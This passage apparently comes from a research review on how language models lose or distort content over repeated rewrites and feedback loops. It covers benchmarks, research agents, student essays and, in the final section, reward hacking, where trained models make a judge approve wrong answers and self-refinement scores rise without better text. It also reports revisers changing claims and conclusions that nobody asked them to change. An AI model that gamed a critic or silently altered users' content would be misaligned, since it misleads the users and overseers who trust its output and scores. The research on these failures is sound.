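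The paper also reports an average slope for each chain, such as a loss of 0.038 per round for the most complex one. These slopes are useful only for ranking the chains. At that rate, a score would fall from 1 to 0 in 27 rounds, but the measured score was still 0.04 after 100.

Rephrasing in English is closer to what a reviser does. Mohamed and colleagues told models to rephrase 30 news passages 100 times in succession while preserving the full meaning. The wording moved away from the original quickly. The passages lost facts more steadily, and this loss had not clearly levelled off by round 100. Chains that mixed several models lost more than chains that used only one.

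Temperature and the wording of the prompt both affected the results of the translation chains. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. With the temperature near zero, Llama's score on French round trips dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. The chains preserved more facts when the prompt explicitly prohibited adding, omitting or changing details than when it only asked for a translation. Each of these tests used one model and 30 passages. All the models in the study had between seven and nine billion parameters, so its scores don't show how much a leading model would lose today.

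### A pull toward certain tones and lengths

Repeated rewriting introduces random errors, some of which can cancel out, but an early experiment found that models also push texts in consistent directions. Perez, Kovač and colleagues passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), with five runs for each text. They tested six models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and tracked toxicity, positive tone, reading difficulty and length.

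They then checked how far the end of a chain depended on its beginning. For a property such as length, let $p_0$ be the value in the original and $p_{50}$ the value after 50 rewrites. They fitted the line

$$p_{50} = I + s\,p_0$$

If $s$ is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the result towards a fixed value, $l = I/(1-s)$, which they called an attractor. Its strength is $1-s$. Suppose a model has an attractor for length at 800 characters with a strength of 0.6. A text of 2,000 characters would then shrink to 1,280 after one chain of 50 rewrites and to 992 after another. At a strength of 1, every text would end up at 800 characters after one chain.

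Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor, but some attractors were stronger than others. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero, while the pull on length was weaker. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, and GPT-4o mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them. The pull was weakest when the model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and stronger when it was told to take inspiration from the text or continue it. A vague request such as "make this better" may therefore leave more room for drift than a narrow one.

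The effect of one rewrite often did not predict the effect of many. On the inspiration task, Mistral 7B produced less toxic texts than Llama 3 8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. Perez and colleagues did not count facts, but repeatedly shifting length or tone in the same direction can affect content. A model can only shorten a text so far before it has to drop claims, and making a complaint more positive can change its meaning.

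### Why a text can stop changing after it has lost something

Long chains of rewrites often settle into a few wordings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds each, along with some Chinese sentences and longer English paragraphs. The models tended to alternate between two wordings rather than produce the ever wider range the researchers expected. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote in round seven that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" a majority from dominating. In round eight it changed the phrase to "acts as a protection to stop", and in round nine it used "safeguard" again.

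The score $\tau$ measures this alternation by comparing each version, from the third round on, with the one two rounds earlier. It is 1 minus the average normalised edit distance between the paired versions, so a value of 1 means that every version exactly repeats the one two rounds earlier. On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60.

The cycle occurs because a model rewording a sentence needs a version that means the same, sounds natural and looks different, and the version that sentence was reworded from already meets all three conditions. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model that earlier version and told it to avoid both versions, it began to rotate among three wordings. Neither switching at random between four prompts nor alternating between four models ended the cycle. Polishing paragraphs, a common request in revision loops, also produced the effect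 ($\tau$ = 0.86, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing them).

Part of the repetition came from the set-up. At each step the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which favours familiar wordings. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

To check the meaning, they compared the embedding of each version with that of the original. The similarity dropped in the first round and then mostly held steady. One of their examples shows a change in meaning that such a score can miss. The original paragraph argues that Australia is the best country in the world, and the first paraphrase keeps that claim. In round three, Australia is "undoubtedly one of the finest places in the world", and by round five it is "truly one of the most remarkable places". Round seven barely changes the wording of round five, so the main claim remains weaker than in the original.

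Another claim changed in the first round. In the original, Australia now makes goods that once came from other countries. In the first paraphrase, products from around the world are available there, and the later versions repeat the mistake. Someone who compared only rounds five and seven would miss both changes.

Whether the wording settles depends partly on temperature. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), Geng, Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase 450 sentences for 50 rounds each. When the models always chose the most probable next word, most sentences soon stopped changing or began repeating in a short cycle. Qwen 2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Given the same original sentence, Llama 3.1 8B replaced "we" with "the story" in the first round, and "we" never reappeared.

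With some randomness in word choice, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer. GPT-4o mini wrote an average of 31 different versions of a news sentence in 50 rounds and 163 in 500. In the last 50 of those 500 rounds, 76% of the news chains still produced at least one new sentence. These results are consistent with the two-step cycles because Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if it differed by even a comma, while Wang and colleagues measured how similar the versions were.

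Geng and colleagues also treated rewriting as a Markov chain, in which the next text depends only on the current one. If $X$ is a probability distribution over possible texts and $P$ is the matrix of probabilities that the model turns one text into another, the distribution after one round is $XP$. Rewriting can raise or lower the distribution's entropy, a measure of its diversity. Entropy rises if everyone starts from the same sentence and random rewriting produces many versions, and falls if people start from many different sentences and the model tends to produce one standard wording.

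Information about the original can only move in one direction. For two distributions $X$ and $Y$,

$$D_{KL}(XP \,\|\, YP) \le D_{KL}(X \,\|\, Y)$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easy it is to tell samples of $X$ from samples of $Y$. Rewriting can preserve the difference between two originals or blur it, but cannot make it clearer. Suppose one council report says that a road closure "probably caused" a drop in pollution and another says that it "caused" the drop. If a model rewrites both as "caused", no later round can work out which report had the hedge. A later round might add "probably" by luck, but it would be equally likely to add it to both. This is a limit on any reviser that sees only the latest draft. It no longer applies if the reviser also receives the original.

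### GPT-5.5 and the 50 abstracts

The strongest evidence that rewriting need not lose much comes from Wu and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. They told the model to preserve every claim, result and number, add no new information, leave good sentences alone and avoid swapping in synonyms. They ran the experiment once at the default temperature and once at temperature 0.

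Most of the editing happened at the start. At the default temperature, the average edit distance between version $t$ and version $t+1$ closely followed the curve

$$\Delta_t \approx A e^{-kt} + c, \qquad A = 0.0585,\; k = 0.923,\; c = 0.0070$$

$A$ sets the size of the early edits, $k$ sets how fast they shrink, and $c$ is the level at which they flatten out. The curve gives an edit size of 6.6% for the first rewrite, 3.0% for the second, 1.6% for the third and 1.1% for the fourth, and then approaches 0.7%. All 50 abstracts met the study's rule for a settled text (two edits in a row below 2%, with little change in length), on average from the third or fourth version, and sooner at temperature 0. A smaller test on 15 abstracts from 2020 gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend on recent abstracts that a model may have helped to write.

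Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the original, the first rewrite and the tenth rewrite of ten abstracts from the temperature-0 run. It gave all three versions full marks for technical fidelity and found the meaning preserved every time. It preferred the tenth rewrite in all ten cases. On a five-point scale, average scores rose from 4.0 to 5.0 for clarity and from 3.5 to 5.0 for scientific style.

This result is encouraging, but the evidence on meaning is thin. Finding no failures in ten abstracts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Models used as judges are also poor at noticing omissions, which are a likely kind of loss when the instruction is to be concise. The judge's scores also don't track the amount of editing very well. The first rewrite made most of the edits and raised the style score by 0.6, while the much smaller edits in the next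 nine rounds raised it by another 0.9. The later edits may have been unusually good, or the judge may have scored the text inaccurately. Wu and colleagues say that human experts would provide a stronger test.

The settling rule cannot show how far a text has moved from the original, because it only compares neighbouring versions. A model that changed 1.9% of the text in every round would count as settled from the start, yet after ten rounds it could have changed nearly a fifth of the text. In this study, the ten steps on the fitted curve add up to about 17%, which is a rough upper limit on how far the average final version can be from the original. Most of the wording must have survived, but changing only a word or two may be enough to remove a condition or strengthen a claim.

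An abstract that comes back unchanged from one rewrite can still change in a later one. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back exactly the same at least once, but 44% still changed in the tenth rewrite. At the final level of 0.7%, the model alters the equivalent of one or two words per round in a 200-word abstract. Swapping "while" for "whereas" is harmless, but changing a word like "may" can alter how certain a claim is.

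### Twenty edits to a real document

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, shows much worse results. It covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, with six sets of documents for nearly every field. Each set has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), five to ten possible editing tasks, and related files that the model doesn't need. The model carries out one task and then reverses it in a separate session. Ten pairs make a chain of 20 edits, and a parser scores the document against the original after each pair.

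The table shows six of the 19 models. A large failure is a drop of at least ten points in a single pair.

| Model | Score after 1 pair | After 5 pairs | After 10 pairs | Chains with a large failure | Share of all loss from large failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
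| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% | 93% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

The three best models lost 25 points on average. A short test would not have predicted the final ranking, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one pair and 16 points apart after ten.

The averages fall smoothly, but a typical document came through several pairs almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. These large failures account for at least 80% of the damage in every model. The stronger models had them later and less often, and GPT 5.4 avoided them altogether in 45% of its chains. You can therefore learn little about the other rounds from checking one in the middle of a chain, and a clean result in one round doesn't make the next check unnecessary.

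Laban and colleagues attributed 70% to 73% of the loss to deletion in GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% in the two Claude 4.6 models, where most of the loss was corruption. Those figures come from counting elements in 38 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis that labelled individual failures by type, the contrast was smaller. Deletion made up 28% to 43% of failures across the models, and corruption was more common than deletion in all of them, although the stronger models still deleted less.

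### Why the loss slows down

It is tempting to take the loss from one pair of edits and project it forward. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after the first pair. If it kept the same share each time, the score after ten pairs would be

$$0.943^{10} \approx 0.56$$

The measured score was 71.5%. The model lost 5.7 points in the first pair and only 0.6 in the tenth, so projecting the first pair's rate of loss onto later pairs considerably overstates the total loss.

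One likely reason is that some documents are more fragile than others. If half the documents never lost anything and the other half lost 11.4% of what remained in each pair, the average after one pair would be 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten pairs it would be 65%, well above the 56% expected if every document lost content at the same rate, because half the documents would still be intact.

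Most of the document sets had fewer than ten tasks, so the later pairs of a task and its reversal repeated earlier ones. To test the effect of this repetition, Laban and colleagues had four GPT models repeat a single pair ten times on one set of documents from each of 50 fields. GPT 5.4 finished with a score of about 87, compared with 67 when the tasks varied. Nearly half the damage from the repeated task came in the first pair. Once the document had taken a form that the model could convert back and forth, it changed little. The abstracts also changed most at the start and then settled when the instruction stayed the same.

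GPT 5.4's loss was slower, but it continued when the team extended the chains to 100 edits. Its score fell to 58.7 and was still declining.

### What the benchmark's numbers leave out

The parsers weight parts of a document differently, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the facts are wrong. The tasks are also more likely to damage a document than ordinary revision is. Many of them require the model to split, convert or reorganise the whole text and then reassemble it, and the score can't be used to tell whether an error came from the first step or the second. The model has no record of its earlier work, and nobody checks the result along the way. The benchmark excludes purely stylistic rewriting because an instruction such as "improve the writing" has no unique reversal.

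Other features make the test easier than real work. In about 17% of the steps examined, the model completed only part of the task, which probably made the change easier to reverse. The documents are also fairly short. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted public discussion, fairly describes it as part of an effort to understand the gap between strong benchmark results and certain real-world tasks. The paper shows that documents can deteriorate badly over a long series of edits, but its 25% figure does not predict the result of any particular job.

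The figure also comes from models that newer ones have replaced. The most recent GPT model in the study dates from March 2026. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, versions released 16 months apart, so current models may well do better. Anyone who needs a figure for a current model can run the benchmark, which is public.

### Reconciling the two results

GPT-5.5 is a newer model than any in DELEGATE-52, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference between almost no detected loss and a loss of 25 points. The experiments differ in at least four other ways.

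| | GPT-5.5 and the abstracts | DELEGATE-52 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The same light polish ten times | Varied transformations, each followed by its reversal |
| Length | One abstract | 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, plus related files that the task doesn't require |
| Instruction | Preserve everything and leave good sentences alone | Carry out a specific change to the document |
| Measure of meaning | One model's ratings of ten abstracts | Parsers that compare every result with the original |

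Document length has a large effect. In Laban and colleagues' tests, GPT 5.4 finished with a score of 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. The gap was only about seven points after the first pair, so a brief trial would have greatly understated the risk to long documents. Removing the extra files raised the final score on the standard documents from 71.5 to 77.8. Most abstracts are well under 1,000 tokens, and Wu and colleagues gave the model only the abstract and title to read.

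Variety in the tasks had an effect of similar size, about 20 points for GPT 5.4. These two factors could explain most of the difference between the studies, though their effects may overlap, so they shouldn't simply be added. There is less evidence about the instruction's effect. The stricter prompt helped in Mohamed and colleagues' translation chains, but they tested it with a small model.

The measures probably explain some of the difference too. GPT 5.4 tended to overrate damaged documents when it judged DELEGATE-52, so a similar judge could have missed errors in the abstracts. But a parser might not have found many more, because GPT-5.5 changed so little of the wording.

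Asking for a light polish of a short text several times is similar to the abstract study, and the main risk is in the first rewrite or two. A loop with a critic is closer to DELEGATE-52, because it usually brings new objections each round, often about a long document. The type of objection should also matter. In single pairs of edits, GPT 5.2 scored slightly lower on tasks that required splitting and merging or sorting content into categories, and slightly higher on local changes to the text. The correlations were weak (around 0.08 for splitting and merging), but they suggest that a request to reorganise a report puts more of its content at risk than a request to correct a date.

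## What changes beyond the points the feedback raised

When a critic asks for one change, the reviser often makes others too. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues reported on five research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. The agents fulfilled over 90% of the requests to add or correct content, but those revisions also damaged an average of 31% of the points the reports already covered. Revisions for format-only requests damaged 21% on average. Experiments vary widely in how well they separate such drift from the requested changes.

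### Safer but less helpful answers in 2022

Bai and colleagues got their rising harmlessness scores and falling helpfulness scores from preference models, which learn from people's past choices to predict which answer people would favour. Scores from a third model, which rated a mixture of the two qualities, also rose with each of the four revisions. The later gains are less certain than the first. Bai and colleagues warn that preference scores become less reliable at high values. When they read the answers themselves, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harm, and that later improvements were harder to see.

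The fall in helpfulness is only weak evidence of drift. Tips on shoplifting are useful to the person who asked for them, so removing them at the critic's request would also lower the score. Revisions may have dropped harmless, useful advice too, but a single helpfulness score combines both losses.

The critiques also had limited influence on the rewriting. They often contained inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Larger models got nearly the same harmlessness scores when they rewrote their answers without a critique. The reviser seems to have relied mostly on the general instruction to remove anything harmful, so someone who compared its changes with the critique alone would wrongly count many of them as drift.

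### Student essays revised by their authors and by models

A fairer test compares the model's revision with the author's own revision after the same feedback. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, all smaller than their developers' best models. They asked for five kinds of revision: general improvement, minimal edits, grammar correction, completion and expansion.

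They then converted every draft into an embedding and plotted these in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essays. GPT-5 mini caused the largest shifts and Claude Haiku the smallest. The essays moved most when the models completed or expanded them, but the shifts were still large when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct only the grammar.

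When asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns and used 40% to 87% more adjectives, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any word type by less than 5%. Losing that many pronouns makes a personal argument impersonal, which is much more than a minimal edit.

One grammar edit reversed the reasoning behind an essay's conclusion. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion, but still concluded that America is not ready. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

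GPT-5 mini made a different kind of change when it revised the opening of another essay. The student had listed the arguments on both sides before supporting self-driving cars. The revision kept that position but replaced the list of objections, including the point that the cars could take business from other industries, with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. It also made the claim stronger by adding that continued investment and deployment are "the responsible course".

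### What the embedding shifts can prove

The shared direction of the shifts is good evidence that the models have a consistent bias. Random errors alone would have produced arrows pointing in different directions on the plot. The plot does not show what the bias is, because embeddings reflect style as well as content, and a more formal, less personal style could by itself move every essay the same way.

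The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changed, since swapping "perks" and "cons" would change what an essay says but might barely shift it. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed the writers' conclusions and pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. Their evidence is a set of examples. Finding out how often this happens would require listing each essay's claims and checking them one at a time.

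The comparison with the students is also weak because some of the expert comments were about claims and evidence, so a model that followed them had to change the content, even when told to correct only grammar. A student who ignored half the comments would have changed less and looked more faithful. But following the comments doesn't explain all of the models' changes, because they changed the essays' emotional tone even more when they didn't receive the comments.

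In a separate trial, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that took no side was about 69% higher among those who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini than among those who wrote without a model.

### Research reports that fulfil the request and lose other content

Chen and colleagues measured drift more directly. Their test suite, MR DRE, has 266 research questions, each with a list of points that experts think a good report should cover. After an agent wrote its first report, a model played the part of a user and gave one of three kinds of feedback:

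- **Content feedback** named one point that the report had missed or covered only in part.
- **Format feedback** asked for a change in presentation, such as adding a glossary or putting key terms in bold.
- **Self-reflection** gave no guidance beyond telling the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

A judge model then scored the points again. The table gives the break rate for each kind of feedback and the share of content requests that each agent fulfilled.

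| Agent | Content requests fulfilled | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Break rate, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
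| Average | 91.9% | 31.5% | 20.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 16% to 28%, which matches each agent's average over the three kinds of feedback.)

When an agent adds the one point a user asked for in content feedback, it also damages, on average, about three in ten of the points the report already covered. The overall coverage score therefore fell after content feedback for every agent except DR Tulu, by as much as 11.5 points on one set of questions.

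The format results are the clearest evidence of drift, because the user had not asked to change the content. Two of the researchers read 50 of the format requests and agreed that an agent could fulfil all of them without changing the report's content. In one example, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir. The rewritten passage has shorter sentences, but it no longer describes Foundry, the company's product for commercial clients. It also adds a claim that Palantir's other product, Gotham, linked financial records and travel logs.

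The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, seems to have raised few false alarms. Two researchers checked 30 points that it had marked as covered before the revision and damaged afterwards, and agreed with about 96% of its judgements. They did not check points it had marked as intact, and models often miss omissions, so the true break rates could be higher.

### Citations that disappear

A revision can keep a claim but lose the evidence for it, so Chen and colleagues also measured the share of cited claims that the cited sources supported. This share fell after content feedback for all four agents they tested. (They left out Tongyi because its developers had not trained it to cite sources.) For OpenAI's agent, it fell by 10 to 17 points, depending on the question set. The average number of supported claims per report dropped from 20.6 to 11.4.

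Sonar did worst under self-reflection. The share of its cited claims that were supported fell by 56 to 67 percentage points, largely because 68% of its revised reports had no citations. The same revisions scored higher for presentation, so a critic that judged only structure and writing would have recorded an improvement.

In another example, a user asked for more detail about the creative abilities of the language model DeepSeek R1. The first report listed 34 sources and cited them in the text. The revised report listed 20 and had no citations in the text, so a reader could no longer tell which source was meant to support which claim. A claim list that records only the claims will miss this kind of loss. For a report that depends on its sources, each entry should also include the source.

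### Earlier corrections that do not last

Chen and colleagues ran some of the tests for three rounds, which produced four versions of each report. The agents continued to fulfil about 90% of the newest requests, but they undid some of their earlier corrections. The share of all requests so far that Sonar's reports met fell from 90% after one round to 66% by the fourth version, even though the earlier feedback was still in the agent's input.

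The team also calculated the score each agent would have reached if it had fulfilled every request and damaged nothing. By the fourth version, OpenAI's agent was 9 points below that score and Sonar was 26 points below, with the other three in between. Three of the five agents did less damage over time, and their average break rate fell from 33% to 21%. But losing a fifth of the covered points in a single late round is still a serious problem, because the user has probably checked those points already and has little reason to check again.

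### An edit plan and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into a list of specific, local edits, and the agent received a fixed instruction to make only those edits and avoid rewriting the whole report. In the second, a separate Qwen3 30B model with web search made the revision in place of the research agent. The table shows the break rates after one round.

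| Agent and feedback | No remedy | Edit plan | Separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu, content | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI, format | 19.1% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| DR Tulu, format | 13.1% | 12.1% | 12.6% |

The improvement under content feedback is large, although the paper is right that neither remedy solves the problem. The edit plan cut the break rate by almost half, and the separate reviser cut it by nearly two-thirds. Reports gained 5 to 6 points of coverage with the separate reviser, whereas without a remedy OpenAI's had lost 3.7 points and DR Tulu's had gained 0.6. The separate reviser also fulfilled slightly more of the requests, so it did not preserve the old content by ignoring the feedback.

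The reviser was a fairly small open model, which suggests that much of the damage comes from asking an agent built for research to edit. The choice of model may also have helped. When Jiang and colleagues asked a Qwen3 30B model to cut up to ten words from a text or add up to 20, it typically left the length unchanged. That is a fault when the task is to hit a word count, but a tendency to leave text unchanged could be useful in a reviser.

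Both remedies did much less for format feedback, perhaps because a request to restructure a report or vary its sentences affects the whole text and is hard to turn into a few local edits. Neither remedy protected the citations in OpenAI's reports. After content feedback, the share of cited claims that were supported fell by 22 points without a remedy, by 26 with the edit plan and by 30 with the separate reviser.

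### Whether newer models have the same problem

The models in MR DRE date from 2025, so its break rates don't describe current research agents. Chen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's stronger o3 agent on ten questions. Its break rate was 19% after content feedback and 8% after format feedback. These rates may be an improvement on the o4-mini agent's, but ten questions are too few to be sure.

Evidence from later models suggests that the problem remains, though it doesn't give a comparable rate. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks that let them retry after feedback. Some revisions addressed every point in the feedback but still failed because they broke requirements that the previous attempt had met.

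Models also change more than necessary when they repair code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines 530 repairs by five leading models that worked but were much larger than the fault required. The extra edits usually went beyond style, such as adding defensive checks around a function or changing the form of its output. An explicit instruction to preserve the original code reduced the problem, which fits the paper's explanation that the models treated the task as delivering robust code rather than making a small repair.

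### Feedback on the research instead of the report

The feedback in MR DRE named a missing point. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) instead tested feedback on how the agent had done its research, such as advice to consult primary legal texts or to look for figures on a topic it had covered only in general terms. The agent had to find the missing facts itself.

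Researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in LangChain's research agent on 50 tasks. The first round of feedback raised scores by 8 to 15 points out of 100. The second round raised DeepSeek's score by another 4 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 1, but GPT-4.1's score fell by 5. In that round, GPT-4.1 met 219 criteria that it had missed before but failed 281 that it had met.

The difference between the models seems to come from how much of the old report they kept. The table shows the share of previously met criteria that each model lost and the share of five-word sequences from the report's second version that reappeared in the third.

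| Model | Lost after self-reflection | Lost in first guided round | Lost in second guided round | Five-word sequences kept in second guided round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.9% | 14.5% | 18.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.7% | 16.9% | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.0% | 13.4% | 9.0% | 26.7% |

GPT-4.1 kept hardly any of its previous wording and only 27% of its citations. In effect, it wrote a new report each time, so it had to find and include every earlier fact again. DeepSeek kept 54% of its citations, lost far fewer criteria, and met a slightly larger share of the remaining ones. Three models are too few to prove that rewriting caused the losses, and DeepSeek also used far more computing power. But the pattern fits the MR DRE result that break rates fell when the reviser was told to make local edits.

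A task about the finances of CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, shows how a full rewrite can corrupt or drop facts that the agent had already found. After feedback to use the company's quarterly filings, GPT-4.1 recovered some of the missing figures but reported that it could not find the operating cash flow for one quarter, so every calculation that depended on that figure failed. The revised report also misstated another quarter's net income, which the first version had given correctly, and omitted a $500 million debt that the first version had listed. The report's score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

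The GPT-4.1 reports that got worse in the second guided round had started it with an average score of 66, while those that improved had started with 45. Chance probably explains some of this gap, since a report with a lucky score will tend to score lower the next time. But a strong report also has few missing points left to add and many existing ones that a rewrite could damage, so another full rewrite is likely to do more harm than good.

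### Whether specific or vague feedback does more damage

In MR DRE, the average break rate was 31% when the user named a missing point, compared with 13% when the user only told the agent to reflect and revise. Chen and colleagues suggest that a specific target leads the agent to edit more aggressively, which also affects unrelated content.

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, revise ideas, code and mathematical solutions for 11 rounds. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it", while others named a goal, such as making an idea more practical or explaining each step of a proof in more detail. After the first few rounds, vague instructions often brought no further improvement or made correct answers wrong. Specific instructions reliably improved the quality they named. In mathematics, 82% of Llama's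 final answers were correct when it was told to elaborate, compared with at most 44% under any of the vague instructions.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted how much of the existing content got worse. Javaji and colleagues mainly measured whether the answer was correct and whether it had more of the requested quality. If a vague instruction leaves a wrong proof almost unchanged, the break rate is near zero but the proof is still wrong. A request to elaborate on every step also covers the whole solution, so the reviser can damage little content outside the request.

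Specific instructions in the second experiment sometimes caused problems too, and what an instruction asked for mattered as much as how specific it was. When Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly revised code to make it run faster, its score for keeping the solution suitably simple fell from 9.3 to 2.4 out of 10. When told to make an idea more novel, most models ended up far from the original idea, though that change was largely requested. Asking for an alternative method in mathematics often left accuracy below 20%.

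The set-up probably also made long loops look worse. In each round, the reviser saw only its latest output and the instruction, without the original problem. On coding tasks, the stronger models' pass rates often fell from high to almost zero by the fourth version. The models may have lost requirements that appeared only in the problem. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' agents could still see the question and all earlier drafts.

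Feedback can be specific about what is missing, or about where to make the change and what to leave alone. The content feedback in MR DRE identified what was missing but often didn't specify where to edit or what to preserve. The edit plan specified where to edit and nearly halved the damage, although some of that reduction may have come from its instruction to avoid a full rewrite. In *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026), GPT-4o similarly produced correct database queries more often when feedback identified the faulty part of a query than when it mostly indicated whether the whole query was right. The paper attributes this to the model correcting that part instead of regenerating everything, but it did not measure how much correct content each kind of feedback preserved.

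Vague feedback also doesn't specify what needs work, so the model may revise the style. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models made targeted corrections when they had a user's feedback and broader stylistic changes when they did not. Similarly, the models in the essay study changed the emotional tone less when they had the expert's comments.

The two studies of research agents differ on how much damage specific feedback causes. Both tested LangChain's agent running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini. Chen and colleagues found that its break rate rose from 8.5% under self-reflection to 38.6% when the user named one missing point. Sabharwal and colleagues found almost no difference between self-reflection (12.9%) and feedback on the research process (14.5%). The second study used different questions and a different judge, and it did not directly compare its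 feedback with requests for single points.

One possible explanation is that an agent rewriting a whole report gives too much attention to the single point in the request, whereas guidance on two or three broad themes may encourage it to keep covering the rest of the subject. This would also explain why break rates in MR DRE fell when the user named several missing points at once. Some of that drop may come from how breaks are counted, though, because a half-covered point counts as existing content and is less likely to get worse once the user has asked for it.

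A low break rate alone doesn't make vague feedback the better choice, because the revision also has to fix something. In Sabharwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 gained a net 13 criteria across all 50 tasks under self-reflection and 208 with guidance, at a similar rate of loss. In MR DRE, though, LangChain's agent did better with the vague instruction. Its coverage rose by 3 to 4 points on each set of questions under self-reflection and fell by 5 to 12 when the user asked for one specific addition. If an agent rewrites the whole report every time, a single small request may not be worth the risk to the rest of it.

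## When the critic is a language model: scores that rise without better text

Many loops use a language model as the critic and run until the score it returns with its comments is high enough. The score can rise because the text is improving or because the text increasingly suits the critic's mistakes. In an early experiment, GPT-3.5 gave its own essays rising scores over several rounds while human raters saw little improvement and finally a decline. The strongest recent models no longer overrate their own work so clearly, but model reviewers still tend to give papers lower scores when the wording is cautious.

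### How a loop can raise the score without training

In machine learning, *reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It usually happens during training, which adjusts a model's parameters to raise its scores. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes training a small Qwen3 model on the verdicts of a judge model. An unchanged copy of the judge approved 65% of the Qwen3 model's wrong answers before the first round of training and 89% afterwards, though the number of wrong answers barely changed.

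A revision loop leaves the model's parameters alone and changes only the text, but the score can come apart from the quality in two ways. One is chance. If a critic wrongly passes a bad draft with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the probability that it passes at least one of $n$ equally bad drafts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a critic wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of eight bad drafts is 57%. Errors on similar drafts are rarely independent, so the real figure would usually be lower, but every extra round gives a bad text another chance to pass.

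The critic's comments can also raise scores without improving the text. Suppose a critic treats confident wording as strong evidence. Its comments will recommend firmer claims, the reviser will supply them, and the next score will go up. This can happen wherever a model's judgment decides when the loop stops, including when the model checks whether a formal statement still matches the original. If the same model also revises the text, it is unlikely to detect a mistake that it would make itself.

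### The essay experiment

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 personal essays that people wrote for college applications before ChatGPT existed. The same model acted as judge and author. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote the essay in response. The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vivid detail and the writer's style, and the judge also gave an overall score. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original.

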